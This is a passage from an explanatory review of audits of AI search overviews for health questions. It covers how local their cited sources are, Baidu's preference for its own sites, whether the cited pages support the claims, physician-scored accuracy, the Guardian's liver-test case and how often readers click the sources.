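Location matters too, since Australia and Nigeria had very different shares of local sources for identical English queries. The results for Malaysia and Singapore also suggest this. Zha and Chang translated the queries only into Chinese, Japanese and Korean, so the "native language" queries for these two countries must have been in Chinese. Pages in Chinese can come from many places, yet around 40% of the sources were local in each country. The Malaysian figure therefore describes Chinese speakers, and Zha and Chang did not test Malay, the national language. Norway and India had only English queries, so their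 low local shares may not apply to people who search in Norwegian or Hindi.

*Sources of Truth* (Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that language affects which websites are cited, separately from the user's country. In June and July 2026, testers asked ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews 20 mental health questions in English. They also asked three of the questions in Spanish, Japanese, Ukrainian, Hindi, Nepali and Twi, a language spoken in Ghana. All the testers were in the United States, but about 65% or more of the citations for the Japanese questions were to .jp websites, as estimated from the published averages. That figure combines all three products, so the share for AI Overviews alone could be different.

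For Spanish, 11.3% of the citations went to sites with a Spanish-speaking country's domain, such as .mx. The share rose to 46.2% when Nguyen and colleagues also counted Spanish-language pages on other sites, most often US government sites. The same change raised the share for Twi from 2.5% to 37.6%. Counting only country domains therefore misses many pages that people can read in their own language. But a page in Spanish isn't necessarily local to someone in Mexico or Spain, so the higher figure doesn't show how many citations went to local sources.

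AI Overviews cited no sources in 30% of the Hindi responses. Each language had only three questions, so one difficult question could account for most of these cases.

### When a credible source gives the wrong local advice

One of the three translated questions was about crisis resources for suicidal thoughts. Suppose someone in Madrid asks it in Spanish and the overview relies on a Spanish-language page from the US government. The page may be accurate and up to date, but it will probably recommend calling 988, the American crisis line, instead of 024, the Spanish one.

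This example is hypothetical. Nguyen and colleagues report where the Spanish questions led overall but not which phone numbers the answers gave, and 988 was the right number for their testers. But none of the credibility ratings in the earlier audits would reveal the problem. The page would get a good domain rating and could meet all the JAMA benchmarks, because neither depends on where the reader lives.

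According to EMARKETER's *AI Overviews stumble on some health queries*, the Guardian found that overviews about normal ranges for liver blood tests did not account for nationality, age, sex or ethnicity. Cape Argus (2026) questioned whether overviews reflect the clinical guidelines and reference ranges that South African doctors use.

For many other questions, a foreign source is fine. The symptoms of diabetes are much the same in Lagos and London, so a good British page may be more useful than a poor Nigerian one. *The different worlds of Google* (von Nordheim, 2023), a study of ordinary search results about conspiracy theories, found that disadvantaged countries seem to benefit from sharing a global language such as English or Portuguese. A low share of local sources is more worrying for questions about emergency numbers, the law, or which medicines and services are available.

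### What Baidu's overviews cite

Baidu has about 64% of China's search market. Its health overviews most often cited Bohe, an independent medical site with articles on diseases and medicines and a directory for hospital appointments. Baidu's own services came next, including its encyclopedia Baike, its publishing platform Baijiahao and Baidu Health.

Baidu's own sites were even more prominent in *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers translated 500 real Bing queries on a wide range of subjects into Chinese, then sent the English and Chinese versions to both search engines from Milan in June and July 2026. Baidu showed overviews for only 4% of the English queries, so the comparison of sources leaves those out.

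| Measure | Baidu, Chinese | Google, Chinese | Google, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries with an overview | 82.0% | 97.6% | 97.0% |
| Average websites per overview | 15.0 | 18.6 | 16.7 |
| Different websites in total | 443 | 2,843 | 2,677 |
| Share of the most cited website | 27.1% | 6.6% | 5.5% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.895 | 0.500 | 0.462 |

The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly citations are spread across websites. It is 0 if every website has the same number and close to 1 if a few have nearly all. Li and colleagues counted Baike, Baijiahao and Baidu's question-and-answer service as separate websites, so Baidu's combined share is probably well above 27.1%. A Baidu overview that lists 15 sources can therefore still depend heavily on Baidu's own websites.

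The two audits disagree about how many sources Baidu cites. Zha and Chang found fewer citations on Baidu than on Google for every group of topics, averaging only about one per answer on Traditional Chinese Medicine. Li and colleagues found 15 websites per overview, not far below Google's figure. The difference in topics could explain some of the gap, because only about 43 of the 500 queries in Li and colleagues' audit were about health. The collection method may matter more, since Zha and Chang used a commercial service and Li and colleagues recorded the page in a browser. Until someone runs the same health queries with both methods, it isn't safe to conclude that Baidu gives readers far fewer sources than Google does.

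For the Chinese queries, Baidu and Google shared only 103 of the 3,183 websites that either one cited. Their answers were much more alike, with a median similarity of 0.813 on a measure where 1 means the software treats two texts as identical in meaning. But this kind of measure mostly reflects whether two texts discuss the same things, so two answers that differed only in the crisis line they recommended could still get a very high score.

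### Traditional Chinese Medicine

Google showed overviews for roughly 90% of Zha and Chang's queries about common conditions, but only about 42% of those about Traditional Chinese Medicine. Baidu matched Google's rate for common conditions and had a higher rate for Traditional Chinese Medicine. Baidu showed overviews least often for topics on which laws vary.

Zha and Chang compared the tone of the answers by having a language model score each one for support for Traditional Chinese Medicine, scepticism about it, advice to see a professional, emergency referrals and safety warnings. Baidu's answers were more supportive of Traditional Chinese Medicine than Google's but also had clearer safety warnings. An answer can do both, for example by recommending a herbal remedy and warning that it interacts with other medicines.

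The comparison used Baidu's Chinese answers from China and Google's English answers from the United States, so the difference could come from the company, the language or the country. Google's Chinese answers from Singapore would have been a closer match, and Zha and Chang had already collected them. The sample was also small, with only 30 queries on Traditional Chinese Medicine. If Google showed overviews for close to 42% of these queries in the United States, there were about 13 overviews to score.

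### What happens in ordinary results

Zha and Chang suggest that overviews favour the search company's own platforms more than ordinary search does, but they couldn't test this because they had no ordinary results for the same queries. They cite a 2014 study by Min Jiang in which 32% of Baidu's ordinary results led to Baidu's own sites, compared with 8% for Google. Baidu therefore favoured its own services long before it introduced overviews. Jiang's searches were about internet events in China, so the 32% is a poor baseline for health searches in 2026.

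Other audits provide some of the missing evidence on YouTube. Deda found that it was far more prominent in German health overviews than in the ordinary results. Sünkler, Lewandowski and colleagues ran 900 health queries on Google's American site for *Information diversity and authority shifts in Google's AI overviews* (2026). YouTube was the second most cited source in the overviews, while the ordinary results favoured clinical authorities. In the English mental health questions, YouTube accounted for 7.7% of the citations in AI Overviews, while all social and video sites together accounted for at most 1.5% in ChatGPT and Perplexity. These results support Zha and Chang's suggestion for YouTube in Germany and the United States, but not for Baidu.

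One audit compares the answers in Baidu's AI overviews with those in its ordinary search results, but not the sources. In *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 12,165 yes-or-no questions from Chinese search logs, more than half of them about health. When the overviews gave a clear answer, it was right 73.8% of the time, compared with 75.2% for the first clear answer in the ordinary results. The team also saved the overviews' citations, so they could check how often each list leads to Baidu's own sites.

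The low local shares may also have little to do with AI. In *Digital hegemonies*, Ballatore, Graham and Sen (2017) studied ordinary Google results for 188 capital cities, before AI Overviews existed. According to Graham's (2017) summary, American websites supplied over half of the first page for 61 countries, and only eight African countries had mostly local content. The best predictor of local content was a country's scientific publishing, ahead of its wealth or internet access. Health searches could follow a different pattern from searches for cities, but Nigerian sites probably didn't dominate the ordinary health results either.

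Someone could use the data from Aral and colleagues to test this for English health queries by counting the .ng and .in addresses in the overviews and in the ordinary results. Searches in Hindi, Malay or Korean would need a new audit.

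## Whether credible sources go with accurate answers

Agnoli and colleagues found almost no relationship between the credibility of the sources that AI Overviews cite and the accuracy of their answers to health questions. Overviews that cited more credible pages were barely more accurate than the rest, and overviews that cited nothing were about as accurate as those with links. This matters because researchers rate the sources of AI Overviews partly because they expect better sources to produce better answers.

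### Whether the cited pages support the text

A good page can improve an answer only if the model uses its content correctly. To check this, Agnoli and colleagues split 3,474 overviews into 24,060 statements, each a paragraph or bullet point with its own links.

| Kind of statement | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cited, and a linked page supported it | 5,735 | 23.8% |
| Cited, but no linked page supported it | 6,440 | 26.8% |
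| Factual, with no citation | 4,996 | 20.8% |
| Heading or conversational text | 4,271 | 17.8% |
| Unclear, usually because a linked page was unreadable | 2,618 | 10.9% |

The linked pages supported 47.1% of the 12,175 cited statements that the team could check. For example, when a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the overview said to keep the child awake, but none of the linked pages gave that instruction.

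The team used HallOumi, a free classifier that estimates the probability that a source supports a sentence. It processed each page in overlapping chunks. A sentence passed if this probability was at least 50% for any chunk of a page linked to its statement. A statement passed if at least half of its factual sentences passed.

Grounding isn't the same as accuracy. An unsupported statement can be true, and a supported one can be false if the page is wrong.

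### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

Two people checked 100 of the statements by hand and judged 67 of them supported. HallOumi labeled 51 of those 67 as supported (a sensitivity of 0.761) and 30 of the other 33 as unsupported (a specificity of 0.909). It mislabels supported statements much more often than unsupported ones, so the 47.1% figure is probably too low.

If the true share of supported statements is s, HallOumi should report 0.761s from the supported statements plus 0.091(1 − s) from the unsupported ones that it wrongly accepts. Setting that total equal to 0.471 and solving for s gives the correction that Agnoli and colleagues used:

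s = (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) ÷ (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.380 ÷ 0.670 = 0.567

The corrected estimate is 56.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 45.3% to 68.6%. The interval is wide because the correction is based on only 100 statements, and the specificity is based on only 33. If HallOumi had correctly rejected 27 of those 33 instead of 30, the estimate would have been 50%. Only one person judged each statement, so we don't know how often two people would have agreed.

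The correction doesn't cover the 4,996 factual statements without a link. Adding them to the 12,175 checkable ones gives 17,171 statements, and a link supported roughly 6,900 of these, or 40%.

### Why another audit found far fewer unsupported claims

Xu and colleagues found that 11.0% of 98,020 claims lacked support. The cited pages didn't mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7% and disagreed with each other on 1.4%. Health had the lowest share of unsupported claims of the 19 topics, at 5.2%, though that figure comes from at most 74 overviews.

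| | Agnoli and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Long health questions | Trending searches, half of them about sport |
| Unit | Paragraph or bullet point | Single fact |
| Pages checked | Those linked to the statement | All readable pages the overview cited, except social media |
| Checker | HallOumi | The language model Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning |
| Unsupported | 52.9%, or 43.3% after correction | 11.0% |

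Agnoli and colleagues point out that the trending queries were much simpler. A page that confirms the date of a sports event is easier to find than one that supports advice about a patient with three conditions. But within their own data, support fell only from 52.2% for the least complex questions to 46.3% for the most complex, and it was 49.9% for single questions of 44 words or fewer.

The unit being checked probably matters more. Suppose a one-sentence bullet point says that babies can start cereal at six months, need iron-rich foods and shouldn't have honey before their first birthday. If the linked page supported only two of those claims, Xu's team would count two out of three as supported, but HallOumi would probably reject the whole sentence. If each claim independently had an 89% chance of being supported, all three would be supported only about 70% of the time.

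Xu's team also accepted support from any page the overview cited. If the honey advice came from an NHS page linked to a different paragraph, Xu's team would count it as supported but Agnoli's team wouldn't. The 11.0% is therefore the better guide to whether an overview's claims appear anywhere in its sources, while the 43.3% is closer to what a reader would find by clicking the link beside a statement.

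HallOumi's strictness also explains some of the gap, but not all of it. Oumi, which developed the classifier, found 67% of statements supported when using it in a separate test of AI Overviews that the New York Times reported in April 2026. That is 20 percentage points higher than the same classifier's uncorrected figure for health questions. The difference must come from the questions or from how Oumi divided the text.

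The figure from Xu and colleagues may be too high, because their software couldn't read social media posts or videos. If those posts and videos supported every claim counted as missing or contradicted in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%.

### How the answers scored with physicians' criteria

The HealthBench questions come with marking schemes written by physicians, so Agnoli and colleagues could also check whether the overviews were accurate. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. An answer might gain 7 for explaining that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, or lose 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one.

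The score is the points earned divided by the maximum available. Suppose an answer can earn 7 points for stating the fact about antibiotics and 5 for advising rest, and loses 8 if it suggests using leftover antibiotics. An overview that states only the fact scores 7 out of 12, or 58%. If it also suggests using leftover antibiotics, its score drops to −1 out of 12.

| Measure | Overviews | Result |
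|---|---|---|
| Accuracy points earned | 3,016 | 54.2% |
| Completeness points earned | 2,922 | 21.6% |
| Contained a claim that physicians had flagged as inaccurate or harmful | 2,065 | 22.2% |
| Passed a general check for factual errors | 861 | 93.4% |
| Sent people to care with the right urgency in an emergency | 413 | 94.9% |

The overviews lost 46 percentage points on accuracy, 89% of them for missing content and 11%, or roughly five points, for stated errors. They scored low on completeness partly because physicians wrote the criteria for chatbot answers, which tend to be longer than overviews.

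The flagged claims are more worrying. For example, physicians had warned against checking blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The 22.2% covers only questions for which physicians had named a specific error to avoid, so it isn't an error rate for all health overviews. Even among overviews that passed the general check, 28% of those with a specific error to avoid made one.

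Overviews did worst on HealthBench's "global health" questions, some of which need advice suited to local guidelines. They earned 19.5% of the points for accuracy and completeness on these questions, compared with 62.0% on questions about emergencies. This fits the concern that a credible source can give the wrong advice for the reader's country, though missing information of any kind would also lower the score.

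OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored the answers. In a test on 3,000 answers, it agreed with physicians slightly more than they agreed with each other. But that test used only the 34 criteria that HealthBench shares across questions, while about 85% of the criteria in this audit each applied to only one question. The scores are therefore less certain than the test suggests.

### Whether better sources went with better answers

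Agnoli and colleagues compared each overview's combined accuracy and completeness score with the quality of its sources using Spearman's correlation, which measures how closely two rankings match. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Measure of the sources | Correlation with the answer's score |
|---|---|
| JAMA benchmarks | −0.05 |
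| HONcode criteria | 0.10 |
| Share of cited statements with support | 0.01 |

The first two correlations are statistically significant because the sample was large (2,973 overviews), but they are very small. Even the HONcode correlation explains only about 1% of the variation in how the answers ranked. The negative JAMA figure may come from consumer health sites and blogs, which often name their authors whether or not their advice is good.

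Errors in the measurements would have weakened any real relationship. The standard formula is:

measured correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect measurement. If both were 0.5, a measured correlation of 0.10 would mean a true one of 0.20. Noise could therefore have hidden a modest relationship, but probably not a strong one.

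A more serious limitation is that each overview answered a different question, so one could score badly because its question had a demanding marking scheme, however good its sources were. Repeating a search often brings up different sources, so researchers could run each question many times and check whether the runs with better sources gave better answers.

The data also include only pages that Google had already chosen. A weak correlation among hospitals, health agencies and commercial publishers doesn't show that overviews would be as accurate if they relied on sites selling miracle cures.

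The 320 overviews without citations averaged 40.4% for accuracy and completeness, and the 3,140 with citations averaged 39.2%. The published test implies a margin of error of about five points either way. The comparison also favours the overviews without citations, because they were more common on high-risk questions, where overviews generally scored higher.

Xu and colleagues state that source quality and support for claims are "largely independent", but they publish no statistic for that relationship. Their figures by topic are weak evidence that the two are related, since the five topics with the best-supported claims, including health and science, all had above-average credibility scores. Topics differ in many other ways, though, so this doesn't establish that better sources produced better support.

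### Three possible explanations

Agnoli and colleagues offer three reasons why accuracy might be unrelated to the citations:

- The cited pages may be out of date or differ from the medical consensus, so using them faithfully wouldn't make an answer more accurate.
- Gemini may rely mainly on what it learned in training, with the retrieved pages having little effect.
- Google's system may write the answer and then look for links that match it.

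These could all be true at once. The last fits Google's statement that it finds supporting pages for a response, although Google also says the model bases its answer on pages it has already retrieved.

The team proposes comparing Gemini's answers without retrieval with AI Overviews, which use retrieval. If the two were equally accurate, the retrieved pages would be adding little. But outsiders can't switch off retrieval in an AI Overview, and a version of Gemini they can control may not behave like the one in Search.

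A more revealing version would give the model the same question with accurate pages, with pages that contain a deliberate error, and with no pages. Suppose the altered pages said that babies can have honey at six months. If the model repeated the error, it would be relying on the pages. If it gave the correct age but still linked to the altered pages, the answer would be coming from its training, and the links would not reliably show that.

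Researchers could test whether the pages themselves are the problem by scoring them against the same physicians' criteria. Pages that scored much higher than the overviews citing them would show that the model had left out or changed useful information. Researchers could do this with the existing audit's data, without running new searches.

### The Guardian's investigation

In January 2026 the Guardian published examples of health overviews that charities and medical experts considered misleading. According to Search Engine Journal's summary of the investigation, one overview told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this advice "completely incorrect" and said following it could leave patients too unwell for treatment. Another overview wrongly listed a pap test as a test for vaginal cancer.

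Google told the newspaper that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots", and that the overviews linked to well-known, reputable sources and recommended seeking expert advice. It said the vast majority of overviews were factual and about as accurate as featured snippets.

In the best-documented case, the overview for the search "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" listed numbers without allowing for differences between patients. According to The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries*, Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust told the Guardian that the overview also lacked a warning that people with serious liver disease can have normal results. Even if such a list exactly matched a reputable page, it could lead someone to skip a follow-up appointment.

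Google removed the overviews for that search and for "what is the normal range for liver function tests". Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed that both searches showed extracts from ordinary results instead. Overviews still appeared for "lft reference range" and a similar search. TechBriefly's *Google removes AI Overviews from medical queries* (2026) reports that these were also gone when TechCrunch checked hours later.

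Google wouldn't comment on individual removals, but it told The Independent and Gizmodo that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and judged many of them "not inaccurate" and supported by high-quality websites. The clinicians' judgment is relevant evidence, but Google didn't publish their review. The quality of the websites is a weaker defence, because it had little to do with accuracy in the larger audit.

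The British Liver Trust (2026) says it noticed the problem in early 2025. Its statement also cites a survey in which 49% of the Patient Information Forum's members had seen inaccuracies or misinformation in overviews on their subject. These organisations produce health information, so they are well placed to spot errors. But the survey counts a member who has seen one bad overview the same as one who sees them every day, and neither it nor the Guardian's examples can show how common such errors are.

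### Whether readers open the links

Few people check an overview against its sources. Pew Research Center (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults, 58% of whom made at least one Google search in March 2025 that produced an AI summary. Users clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits to pages with a summary, according to Slashdot's *Google Users Are Less Likely To Click on Links*. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one.

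The searches with and without summaries differed in other ways, so the summaries may not have caused the whole drop. A randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, which Xu and colleagues cite, provides better evidence. In the experiment, Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% and didn't make users more satisfied.

People report more checking than the browsing data might suggest. In *AI Reputation Reckoning* (2025), a survey of 1,000 American adults by the communications consultancy APCO, 77% said they read AI summaries and 26% said they clicked through to verify the sources. This is compatible with Pew's finding because Pew counted visits and APCO counted people. Someone with a 1% chance of clicking a source on each visit would have a 26% chance of clicking at least once in 30 visits. Neither study was specific to health overviews, and people may check more carefully when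 they are worried about a symptom.

Many readers trust the answers anyway. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed more than 1,600 American adults in April 2025 and found that 63% considered AI-generated health information somewhat or very reliable, though only 8% of all respondents chose "very". Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues (2026) report in *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* that Americans still see health care providers as more accurate than other sources.

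Citations may increase that trust even when nobody opens them. According to Agnoli and colleagues, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that people trust language models more when their answers include citations. That study wasn't about Google's health overviews, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

Credible sources most help the few people who click on them. A parent who opens an NHS page can read the full advice, including any warning the overview left out. For someone who reads only the overview, a link to the NHS is useful if it makes the answer more accurate, and so far there is little evidence that it does. The link could also do harm by making a wrong answer look trustworthy.

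In November 2026 the liver charity, now called Liver UK (2026), joined Cancer Research UK and others in asking the British government to set safety standards for AI health information. They want answers based on trusted UK sources and proper monitoring of the effects on patients. Better sources would help people who click on them and could correct some advice that is wrong for Britain. But only checks on the answers and their effects would catch an overview that cites the NHS and still gets the advice wrong. Outsiders can't easily do that monitoring. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when AI advice harms someone, no record of it exists outside the company's platform.
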